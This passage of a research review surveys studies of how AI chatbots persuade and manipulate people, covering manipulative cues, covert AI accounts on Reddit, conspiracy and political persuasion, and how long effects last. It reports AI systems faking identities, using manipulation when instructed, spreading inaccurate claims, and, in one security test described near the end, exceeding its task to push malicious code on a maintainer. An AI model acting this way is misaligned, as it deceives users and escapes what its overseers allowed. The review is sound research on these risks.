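Among people who kept chatting, 33% reacted negatively when the companion grabbed their arm, and 21% did so when it pleaded. People who read these more forceful replies were also much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, although people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure trust, and what people say they would do with an imaginary app is only a rough guide to what real users would do. Still, the results suggest that a company would profit more from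 making users curious than from making them feel guilty.

### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of pressure together in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments in which 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and told it not to deceive or invent information with the other half.

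The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues:

- false urgency or scarcity
- false promises
- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- pressure to conform
- turning people against another group
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt the information around them

False urgency, for example, meant pressing someone to decide by stressing a short timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. Another language model labeled the cues in every reply in the policy conversations, and the researchers calculated the share of replies with at least one cue.

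| Policy conversations | Cards | Gemini without instructions to manipulate | Gemini with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Opponents who changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Others whose view became much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |

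Gemini used cues more than three times as often when it had instructions to manipulate, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions. The confidence interval for the difference in the share of people who changed sides runs from about −2 to +10 percentage points, so the extra cues may have had a modest effect but clearly did not triple the model's influence. Participants rated the two versions equally helpful and the manipulative one slightly less balanced.

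The instructions to manipulate mattered more in the other two domains. When Gemini argued against the supplement that people preferred, 55% switched if it had those instructions and 41% if it did not. Among people who already leaned towards the investment it promoted, 49% moved much further in that direction with the instructions and 42% without them. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the counting model only on that subject, so these differences may come from the cues or from other effects of the instructions. In the health conversations, people also found the manipulative version more knowledgeable and less repetitive.

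The count is approximate. The counting model's labels matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched those of ordinary raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 8.8% and 30.3%, because the same model labeled both sets of replies. But they make it harder to study individual cues.

Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. As in the charity chats, people's resistance may have prompted the appeals to guilt. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons. Fear, guilt and disparagement of other groups were the most frequent cues, so the study provides little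 evidence about false urgency.

This evidence comes from one model under two sets of instructions, so it can't show whether models that manipulate more are generally more persuasive. Results in India also differed from those in the United Kingdom and the United States on most measures.

### Covert accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted there with AI accounts. The accounts tailored some arguments to personal details, such as age and political views, that other models had inferred from users' past posts. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment, Reddit banned the accounts and allowed the moderators to release the comments.

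Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of these comments.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or report | 74.8% |
| Agreed with or conceded something | 72.6% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
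| Claimed an identity of its own | 42.9% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 3.9% |

The AI accounts falsely claimed to belong to social groups, do particular jobs or have lived through particular events. One said it worked in tech, then described construction workers it had supposedly met. Such claims could persuade through liking, if readers felt that the writer was similar to them, or through authority, if the writer seemed to know the subject at first hand.

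Jaidka and Ahmed described the comments but did not analyse whether they changed anyone's mind. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, so the comments persuaded some people, but the totals do not show which tactics helped. Even matching each delta to a comment would not settle this, because nobody assigned the tactics at random. Accounts were probably more likely to claim a relevant identity in discussions about race or religion than in those about films, and people may be more willing to change their minds on some of these subjects than on others.

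The frequencies also partly reflect how the accounts worked. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked one. A tactic may be common because that model tended to pick replies that used it, whether or not human readers found it persuasive. The released data do not show which model wrote a comment or whether it used personal details about the reader.

Jaidka and Ahmed note that people on the forum make fewer claims to authority and disagree less. But they took the human figures from earlier papers instead of the same discussions, so differences in topic could explain some of the gap. To measure what a claimed identity adds, researchers would need to have an AI make the same argument with and without the claim, and tell participants afterwards that the identity was invented. If the claim works by making the writer seem similar or experienced, it should lose most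 of its effect on readers who already know that the writer is an AI.

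## What changes beliefs within one conversation

The Reddit accounts mixed invented identities with arguments and citations. Other researchers have tried to separate the effects of psychological technique and plain information by telling language models to rely on one or the other. Most measured opinions on a 0-to-100 scale before and after a conversation.

### Conspiracy theories and elections

Arguing with a language model can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In a study reported in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and explain why they found it convincing, then had a language model argue against those reasons. The results are hard to reconcile with the view, often argued by psychologists, that people believe conspiracy theories for reasons other than evidence, such as loyalty to a group. If that were so,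 counterevidence should change few minds. *Just the Facts*, a 2026 follow-up by the same team, reports that belief fell by a *d* of 0.79 in one experiment and 1.15 in another, far above the typical 0.22 for a single message or programme.

The original experiments did not show that the evidence caused the change, because the model was also polite and patient, and the researchers had described it to participants as neutral.

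*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also tested a model that could not use factual claims, and it was far less persuasive, as Costello and colleagues report. The models' factual claims were not always accurate, and Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), warned of uneven inaccuracies "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

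### Eight strategies compared

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, compared information with psychological strategies on a much larger scale. Across three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models argued for 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. For each one, the researchers randomly chose one of eight instructions. The basic instruction told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. The others told it to:

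- give plenty of facts and evidence (information)
- draw out the person's views before arguing (deep canvassing)
- share experiences and build a narrative (storytelling)
- show that other people agree, especially similar people (norms, a form of social proof)
- connect the position to the person's moral values (moral reframing)
- use rhetoric from debates in the UK Parliament (debate)
- choose freely among all of these

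The information instruction worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while the basic instruction shifted them by 8.3. No other strategy beat the basic instruction by more than 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse.

These differences are small, since a model with no particular strategy achieved almost four fifths of the best strategy's effect. Commitment escalation likewise added little to the other strategies in the petition experiment. Listening may still help despite the poor result for deep canvassing, because human canvassers have used the method to change attitudes durably. The conversations averaged seven turns, so a model that spent the first few asking questions had fewer left for its arguments.

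Tailoring the argument to the person mattered even less. Giving the model personal information, such as the person's age, political views and reasons for their initial opinion, added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Counting claims

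To find out why information worked, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the conditions could explain.

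That leaves more than half unexplained, and one result suggests that something other than the number of claims matters a lot. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. For models with openly available weights, this added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for less than half a point. The chosen replies must have been more persuasive for some other reason, perhaps that their claims were more relevant.

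Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. A model with access to web search rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, but the information instruction lowered that share, from 78% to 62% for GPT-4o's March 2025 version. In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, opinions shifted by 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The inaccurate claims may have made the models more persuasive, or models that had to produce many claims may have run out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test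 of whether inaccurate claims make a model more persuasive.

Newer models may make even more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that made about two claims per message when given the same persuasion instruction, compared with 0.7 in the earlier experiments.

### Laypeople, champion debaters and canvassers

Earlier research had found machines and people about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, found no overall advantage for either. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies with 17,422 participants looked only at language models and found them about as persuasive as people. Both meta-analyses cover models older than today's, and neither shows how a current model would compare with people chosen for their skill at persuasion.

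Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the 2026 study that also compared Claude with fundraisers for Save the Children. In three experiments on attitudes, people exchanged typed messages about a UK policy with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models were given the information instruction from the earlier research. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the policies and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

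| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Skill helped, since the debaters shifted opinions almost twice as far as the ordinary workers. But none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

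For the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but were only 1.0 point more persuasive (interval −0.5 to 2.5) and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead vanished when the researchers made it write shorter messages more slowly. Before coaching, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per message, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between it and the coached debaters was zero, with an interval of about 1.7 points either way. The restricted AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one. Because the researchers randomly assigned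 people to one version or the other, this is good evidence that length and speed together gave the AI its lead, but weaker evidence about why they did.

### What the number of claims can explain

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's long, fast messages worked because they contained more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a line fitted to the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the average shift in opinion (*R*² = 0.89).

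The correlation of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes 13 group averages, and individual people vary far more than averages do. The groups also differed in many ways besides the number of claims. The AI wrote more, answered faster and knew more about most subjects than an ordinary online worker. If any of these differences made persuaders more effective and also led them to make more claims, it would produce the same correlation. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone is a less likely cause.

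Restricting the AI doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because it also changed other parts of the conversation. People rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, but they also enjoyed the conversation less and felt less understood. A better test would keep the length and speed of the messages the same and randomly vary how many claims they contain.

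The number of claims also doesn't easily explain why the restricted AI and the coached debaters tied. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies that the debaters then made between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Yet when the AI went from 12 claims to 37, a proportional increase similar to the gap between the debaters and the restricted AI, it gained 4.2 points. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they persuaded people in some other way.

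Even if making more claims does increase persuasion, the reason is unclear. People may be responding to the content, either because each claim adds a little to the case or because a longer list is more likely to include the one fact that matters to them. They may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong or the writer is an expert, without weighing the claims themselves. Or the claims may arrive too fast for people to think of objections. If so, we would expect the AI's influence to fade faster than that of human persuaders, but it did not.

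### Taking the facts away

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested the role of information more directly by removing parts of the original conversations about conspiracy theories. They randomly assigned 1,290 Americans who believed such a theory to different versions of the conversation, including these four:

| Instruction to the model | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Argue against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
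| Inform the person without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Persuade with messages as short as possible | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version differed reliably from the first. Without facts, the model told stories, drew analogies and asked people to consider those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. These techniques produced at most about a third of the original effect. The true share may be lower, because in a second experiment belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

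The instruction removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which of them people need. In a further analysis of the conversations, belief fell more when the model rebutted the person's claims and when it cited sources or expert consensus. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy had no clear relation to the change in belief. Citing experts is an appeal to authority, so at least one of Cialdini's principles may have helped. But the experiment didn't randomly assign each method separately, and the model may have cited experts more often when the evidence against a theory was strongest.

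The short version is the most useful test of whether volume matters. It halved the word count and cut the claims per conversation from 26 to 18. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, but the largest loss within the interval is 1.5. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted claims differently and studied different beliefs. Still, people had less to read and more opportunity to object, so the original model is unlikely to have succeeded by overwhelming them.

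This result is compatible with the experiment with the debaters. The model in *Just the Facts* had each person's reasons before the conversation began, so it could answer them briefly. Even in its short conversations, it wrote almost 600 words, compared with roughly 350 from the restricted AI. Beyond some point, further claims may add little, provided that the earlier ones are relevant.

A single message can achieve much of this without a conversation. In the second experiment, one message that addressed the person's own theory had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full exchange (interval 58% to 101%). In the political experiments, a generic 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, according to the figures from Hackenburg and colleagues. Conversation therefore seems to help, but most of the effect doesn't depend on techniques that need several turns, such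 as building rapport or asking for ever larger commitments.

### Arguing for a false belief

If people respond to evidence, a model might be more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue either for or against it.

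| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and people rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against. But 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the unsafeguarded model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After another conversation in which the model rebutted its own false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

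Telling the model to be accurate made it much less able to mislead people. This was partly because it did not argue for the theory as instructed in about 15% of the conversations. But even when it did, it had only 64% of the effect of the standard model. The number of relevant factual claims per conversation hardly changed between these experiments, at about 12 or 13. This is a further sign that the content of the claims matters as well as their number, although each experiment recruited a separate group of people and the claim counts combine arguments for and against.

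The model could still mislead people with accurate statements, for example by stressing a suspicious coincidence and leaving out the ordinary explanation. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. Someone fact-checking each claim separately could miss this kind of deception.

Newer models differed greatly when told to promote a theory and permitted to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore build capable models that resist such instructions, but not all of them had done so.

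### Shortcuts and reasons

Cialdini's principles mostly describe shortcuts that let people agree without examining the merits for themselves. These shortcuts alone poorly explain why conversations with AI change beliefs. Social proof and appeals to shared values worked less well than information, and stories and empathy without facts achieved little.

But the results don't show that people weigh evidence carefully either. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A conversation with 37 factual claims in 14 minutes fits neither description well. It offers reasons, but nobody could check them all in that time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, in the experiments with human persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to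 whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

A plausible explanation is that people follow the argument but take its facts on trust. This would explain why removing the facts makes a conversation so much less persuasive, since it leaves little argument to follow. It would also explain why a short, relevant argument can work as well as a long one, and why false claims can persuade as well as true ones. Trusting a source that seems well informed is itself a shortcut, and usually a sensible one. Researchers could test this explanation by giving some people the time and tools to check claims during the conversation. If the explanation is right, checking should make false arguments lose much more of their persuasive effect than true ones.

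This account concerns beliefs, whereas Cialdini developed his principles mainly to explain why people agree to requests. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, facts lost their advantage when the aim was to get people to sign. Shortcuts may therefore matter more when people have to act, even if they do little to change what people think.

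## Whether small shifts add up over weeks

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions a few minutes after a single conversation. But many people use the same chatbot for months, so a persuader could aim for a small change each time. It would argue for something close to what the person already thinks, wait until their view has moved, then argue for something slightly further on. Commitment escalation works similarly, but with promises instead of beliefs.

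### Staying close to what people already think

The idea comes from social judgment theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961. They gave people statements on an issue, ordered from one extreme to the other, and asked which ones they could accept and which they objected to. The statements a person accepts make up their latitude of acceptance, and those they object to make up their latitude of rejection. According to the theory, people see a message in or near their latitude of acceptance as closer to their own view than it is, and tend to move towards it. They see a message deep in their latitude of rejection as more extreme than it is, and move towards it only a little or even move away. The more an issue matters to someone, the more positions they reject.

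Suppose Maria's support for a wealth tax is 30 on a 100-point scale, and she can accept any position within 15 points of her own, a range called her latitude of acceptance. If a chatbot argues for 80, she will probably dismiss it. If it argues for 40, she might move to 33. She can then accept positions up to 48, so the chatbot argues for 43 the following week. This works only if each shift lasts until the next conversation and the range moves with her opinion. If the range stays where it was, her support should stop rising at around 45.

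Hovland, Harvey and Sherif (1957) found early evidence that persuasion depends on how far a message is from the listener's own position. They played speeches about the prohibition of alcohol to people in Oklahoma. Listeners who were far from a speech's position thought the speech was unfair and seldom changed their minds. But the people furthest from a speech were often also the most committed to their views, which could explain the result just as well.

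Bochner and Insko (1966) avoided this problem by randomly varying the distance. Students read an essay that recommended anything from eight hours of sleep a night down to none. The most persuasive recommendation was three hours when the supposed author was a YMCA instructor and one hour when he was a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist. Students resisted the most extreme messages, but the distance that changed opinions most was large, and it was larger for the more credible author.

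This is a problem for the strategy of small steps. A message close to someone's view can move them only a little, so a persuader whom people consider well informed may do better with a bold argument. Language models have succeeded this way, for example by arguing openly against people's conspiracy theories.

Repetition makes a claim more convincing, up to a point. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, to judge whether plausible statements were true. The students grew more confident in the repeated statements but not in new ones. When Cacioppo and Petty (1979) repeated a persuasive message, agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but lower again after five, when people had begun to find the message tedious and argue against it. A language model can make the same point in different words each time, which may delay the tedium.

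### Shifts that last and shifts that fade

Whether small shifts add up depends mostly on how much of each one survives until the next conversation. Suppose each conversation moves someone by *s* points and a fraction *r* of any shift survives. After *n* conversations, the total is *s*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), or simply *ns* if nothing fades. With weekly conversations worth 2 points each, the totals are as follows:

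| Share that survives each week | After 1 conversation | After 4 | After 8 | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 points | 8 | 16 | No limit |
| 80% | 2 points | 5.9 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 points | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 20% | 2 points | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If half of what remains of each shift fades every week, the total never passes 4 points, even after years of conversations. Four weeks after the last conversation, only about a quarter of a point is left. Even these figures are probably too high, because they assume that the eighth conversation works as well as the first, and the best arguments will probably come early.

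### How beliefs move during a conversation

Small shifts might also add up within a single conversation, message by message. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They asked Americans to rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of the AI's messages and at the end. In the standard version, GPT-5 sent four messages on a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". It argued for the claim if the person had initially rated it at 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

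Some people's ratings changed much more than others'. Moore and colleagues used an algorithm to sort 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. In one group of 44 people, ratings moved by an average of about 4 points. In the other group of 40, they moved by about 44 points, shifting sharply early in the conversation and then drifting partway back before settling.

Sorting people like this may make the contrast look sharper than it is. The algorithm divides people into groups even if their shifts vary smoothly from small to large, and Moore and colleagues say that the groups differ mainly in total movement. Some of the early change may also be a correction of a careless first answer. GPT-5 always argued against the side people had started on, so anyone who had rated the claim too high or too low by mistake would seem to move toward GPT-5's position as soon as they were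 asked again. Answering the same question after every message may then have encouraged people to stick to a number.

Even so, the ratings look more like one jump followed by a partial reversal than a series of small steps. GPT-5 had no instructions to persuade people gradually, so the experiment does not show how well that strategy would have worked.

Moore and colleagues also found that messages relying more on authority were associated with smaller changes, both in a group of 32 people and in 750 debates from earlier research, but nobody assigned the message styles at random.

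If researchers studied weeks of persuasion using language models in place of people, the results would probably make repetition look far more powerful than it is. Moore and colleagues had ordinary language models play the target of persuasion. The models changed their ratings by 8 to 10 points more when the persuader only repeated at every turn that the claim was true (or false) than when GPT-5 gave arguments.

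### How long a change lasts

How much of a shift lasts seems to depend on the subject and on how long researchers wait to measure it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that belief in conspiracy theories fell after their original conversations, and that the drop had not shrunk two months later. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the shift in opinion remained after several weeks, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

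Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 of the people who had discussed UK policies with AI models, debaters, canvassers or ordinary online workers rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero.

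| Conversation | Time until the later test | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AI against conspiracy theories | 2 months | About all |
| AI on election candidates | Several weeks | About a third |
| AI on UK policies | 10 months (median) | 14% |
| Humans on UK policies | 10 months (median) | 5% |

After ten months, the AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, but it is unclear whether its effect faded more slowly than theirs. The intervals range from 3% to 26% for the share of the AI's effect that survived, and from 0% to 26% for the humans'. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months can't come just from people telling researchers what they want to hear. That seems right, since few people would remember after that long what answer a researcher had hoped for.

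The effect on donations was less durable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, people made a new decision about giving, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it. Claude's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 percentage points on the day to 1.4 (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

A drop in conspiracy belief may last longer than a changed view on policy because of what people hear between conversations. Someone who has learned the ordinary explanation for a suspicious detail may seldom hear the theory again, and will find support for the correction if they look it up. People who change their minds about a government policy keep hearing the other side from politicians, friends and newspapers. The truth of the argument may also matter, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell, including how soon people were retested.

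If about a third of a political shift survives each month, the combined effect of monthly conversations would level off at about one and a half times the effect of a single one. The shifts could add up more steadily if the persuader talked to people more often and the conversations kept returning to the subject.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested whether such shifts add up in ordinary use. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

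| What people experienced | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 pp |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 pp |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the eight weeks of covert arguments. If the groups were about equal in size, the difference between their final attitudes would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations either way, or less after adjusting for earlier opinions. The covert arguments may therefore have had no effect, or up to about a third of the effect of the open conversation.

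Such a small shift could have two explanations. The topic may rarely have come up, so most people saw too few arguments for any effect to accumulate. Or people may have seen the arguments regularly, but each shift may have been tiny or faded before the next. We can't tell which is right from the figure of 0.034 without a count of how often each person's chatbot had a chance to argue.

Fading alone probably can't explain what Kalla found after eight weeks. If a covert argument were as powerful as the open conversation and a third of its effect lasted, as in the election experiments, a single argument would leave a shift of 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times what Kalla found. Either the topic came up rarely, or an argument that a chatbot slips into another conversation is much weaker than an open one.

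The autocomplete experiments suggest that the rarity of relevant conversations played a large part. Covert suggestions changed opinions in those experiments, but the researchers had told everyone to write about the topic. In Kalla's experiment, people chose what to talk about. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy, and even someone who does mention it may only want a quick fact.

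Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a strong point against the fear that a company could quietly shift its users' politics. But the chatbot in this study waited for users to raise the subject, so the result is less reassuring about one that raises it first. The study also doesn't clearly test gradual persuasion, because the chatbot argued against a person's view whenever possible instead of starting near that view and advancing in small steps.

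Researchers could separate dose from accumulation by randomly assigning people to have one, four or eight open conversations on the same subject, then measuring their attitudes a month after the last conversation. If shifts accumulate, eight conversations should leave a much larger effect than one.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, came closer to testing this by repeating conversations about sustainable shopping. They assigned 576 Americans to talk to an animated character that spoke aloud, a text chatbot or nobody. The character was a beluga whale, a likeness of Greta Thunberg or Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. Immediately after the first session, people who had talked to any of the characters chose more sustainable products on screen than people who had talked to nobody, while the text chatbot made almost no difference.

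The researchers held a middle session, then tested people again after about two months, before a final conversation. Only the whale's group still chose significantly more sustainable products than the control group. Its advantage was about as large as the immediate effects, so there is little sign that the extra session added anything. But half the participants had dropped out by then, and the whale did not do significantly better than the other animated characters. A technical fault also left usable records of the middle session for only 142 people, too few to show how the effect developed from one session to the next.

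### The dispute over effects outside experiments

If AI is more persuasive than champion debaters, its influence should be visible outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for it in politics and on social media and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of it, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls.

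This is weak evidence about chatbots. AI-generated advertisements aren't conversations, and the experiments found large effects in conversations that lasted several minutes. We also can't tell from election results whether Republicans would have lost by more without the spending, and an effect of a point or two would be hard to see next to a polling error of four.

The campaigns' text-message chatbots are closer to the experiments, although CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns as using the technology to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in contact for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. The low response rate shows that it is hard to start a conversation, but it doesn't measure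 what the conversations achieved.

Tadepalli also points to covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on operations using its models covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report is from 2024, and posts from unknown accounts are again a poor proxy for conversations.

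Tadepalli says experiments test "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention, tend to trust the chatbot, and may not hold their views strongly. Simon also thinks that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. That saving would matter to a campaign, but it is modest for a technology that can hold many conversations at once.

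The average effect of AI persuasion across a population depends on how many people are willing to talk with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with one. If each of the 73 moved by 12.9 points, as people did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average shift across all 8,000 would be roughly 0.12 points, falling to less than 0.02 after ten months.

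These shifts could spread if people repeat what a chatbot told them. Costello and colleagues tested this by having people write mock social media posts after discussing a conspiracy theory with a model. Conversations that refuted the theory had a large effect on the posts. Those that promoted it raised belief but had little effect on what people wrote. False claims from a chatbot may therefore spread less than their effect on private belief would suggest.

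These limits apply less to an assistant that people already consult every day than to a stranger's chatbot that must first persuade people to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI's influence may come to depend on how often people talk to it. Kalla's result suggests that daily use is not enough if the subject seldom comes up, but the experiment covered only one economic policy. People who regularly ask a chatbot about the news, their health or their investments would give it many more opportunities to persuade them.

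Influence can also do harm when it reaches only a few people. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers, and of extremist groups using it to recruit. The institute cautions that these cases don't show how effective the influence was. In one of its own tests, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. An attack like that needs to persuade only one person once, even if that person changes their mind a month later.

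## Whether it matters that people know the persuader is a machine

The AI accounts on Reddit and the AI friend on WhatsApp posed as people, while the bank's chatbot and the companion apps were openly machines. This difference matters little if people respond to a machine just as they do to a person. But if they resist once they know, results from disguised machines won't carry over to ordinary chatbots, and labeling chatbots as AI would protect people.

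### Computers as social actors

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon argued from the 1990s onwards that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. This thesis, known as "computers are social actors", is the strongest reason to expect compliance techniques to work for chatbots. Reeves and Nass (1996) extended it to pictures and other media as the "media equation", meaning that media equal real life. According to the textbook A First Look, they took an established finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a machine, and reran the experiment.

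Nass and Moon described politeness and reciprocity towards computers as overlearned behaviour, habits so well practised that they need no thought. They rejected the explanation that people believe computers are like humans. If they are right, labelling a chatbot as a machine should not change how people respond to it, because the people in their experiments already knew they were using a computer.

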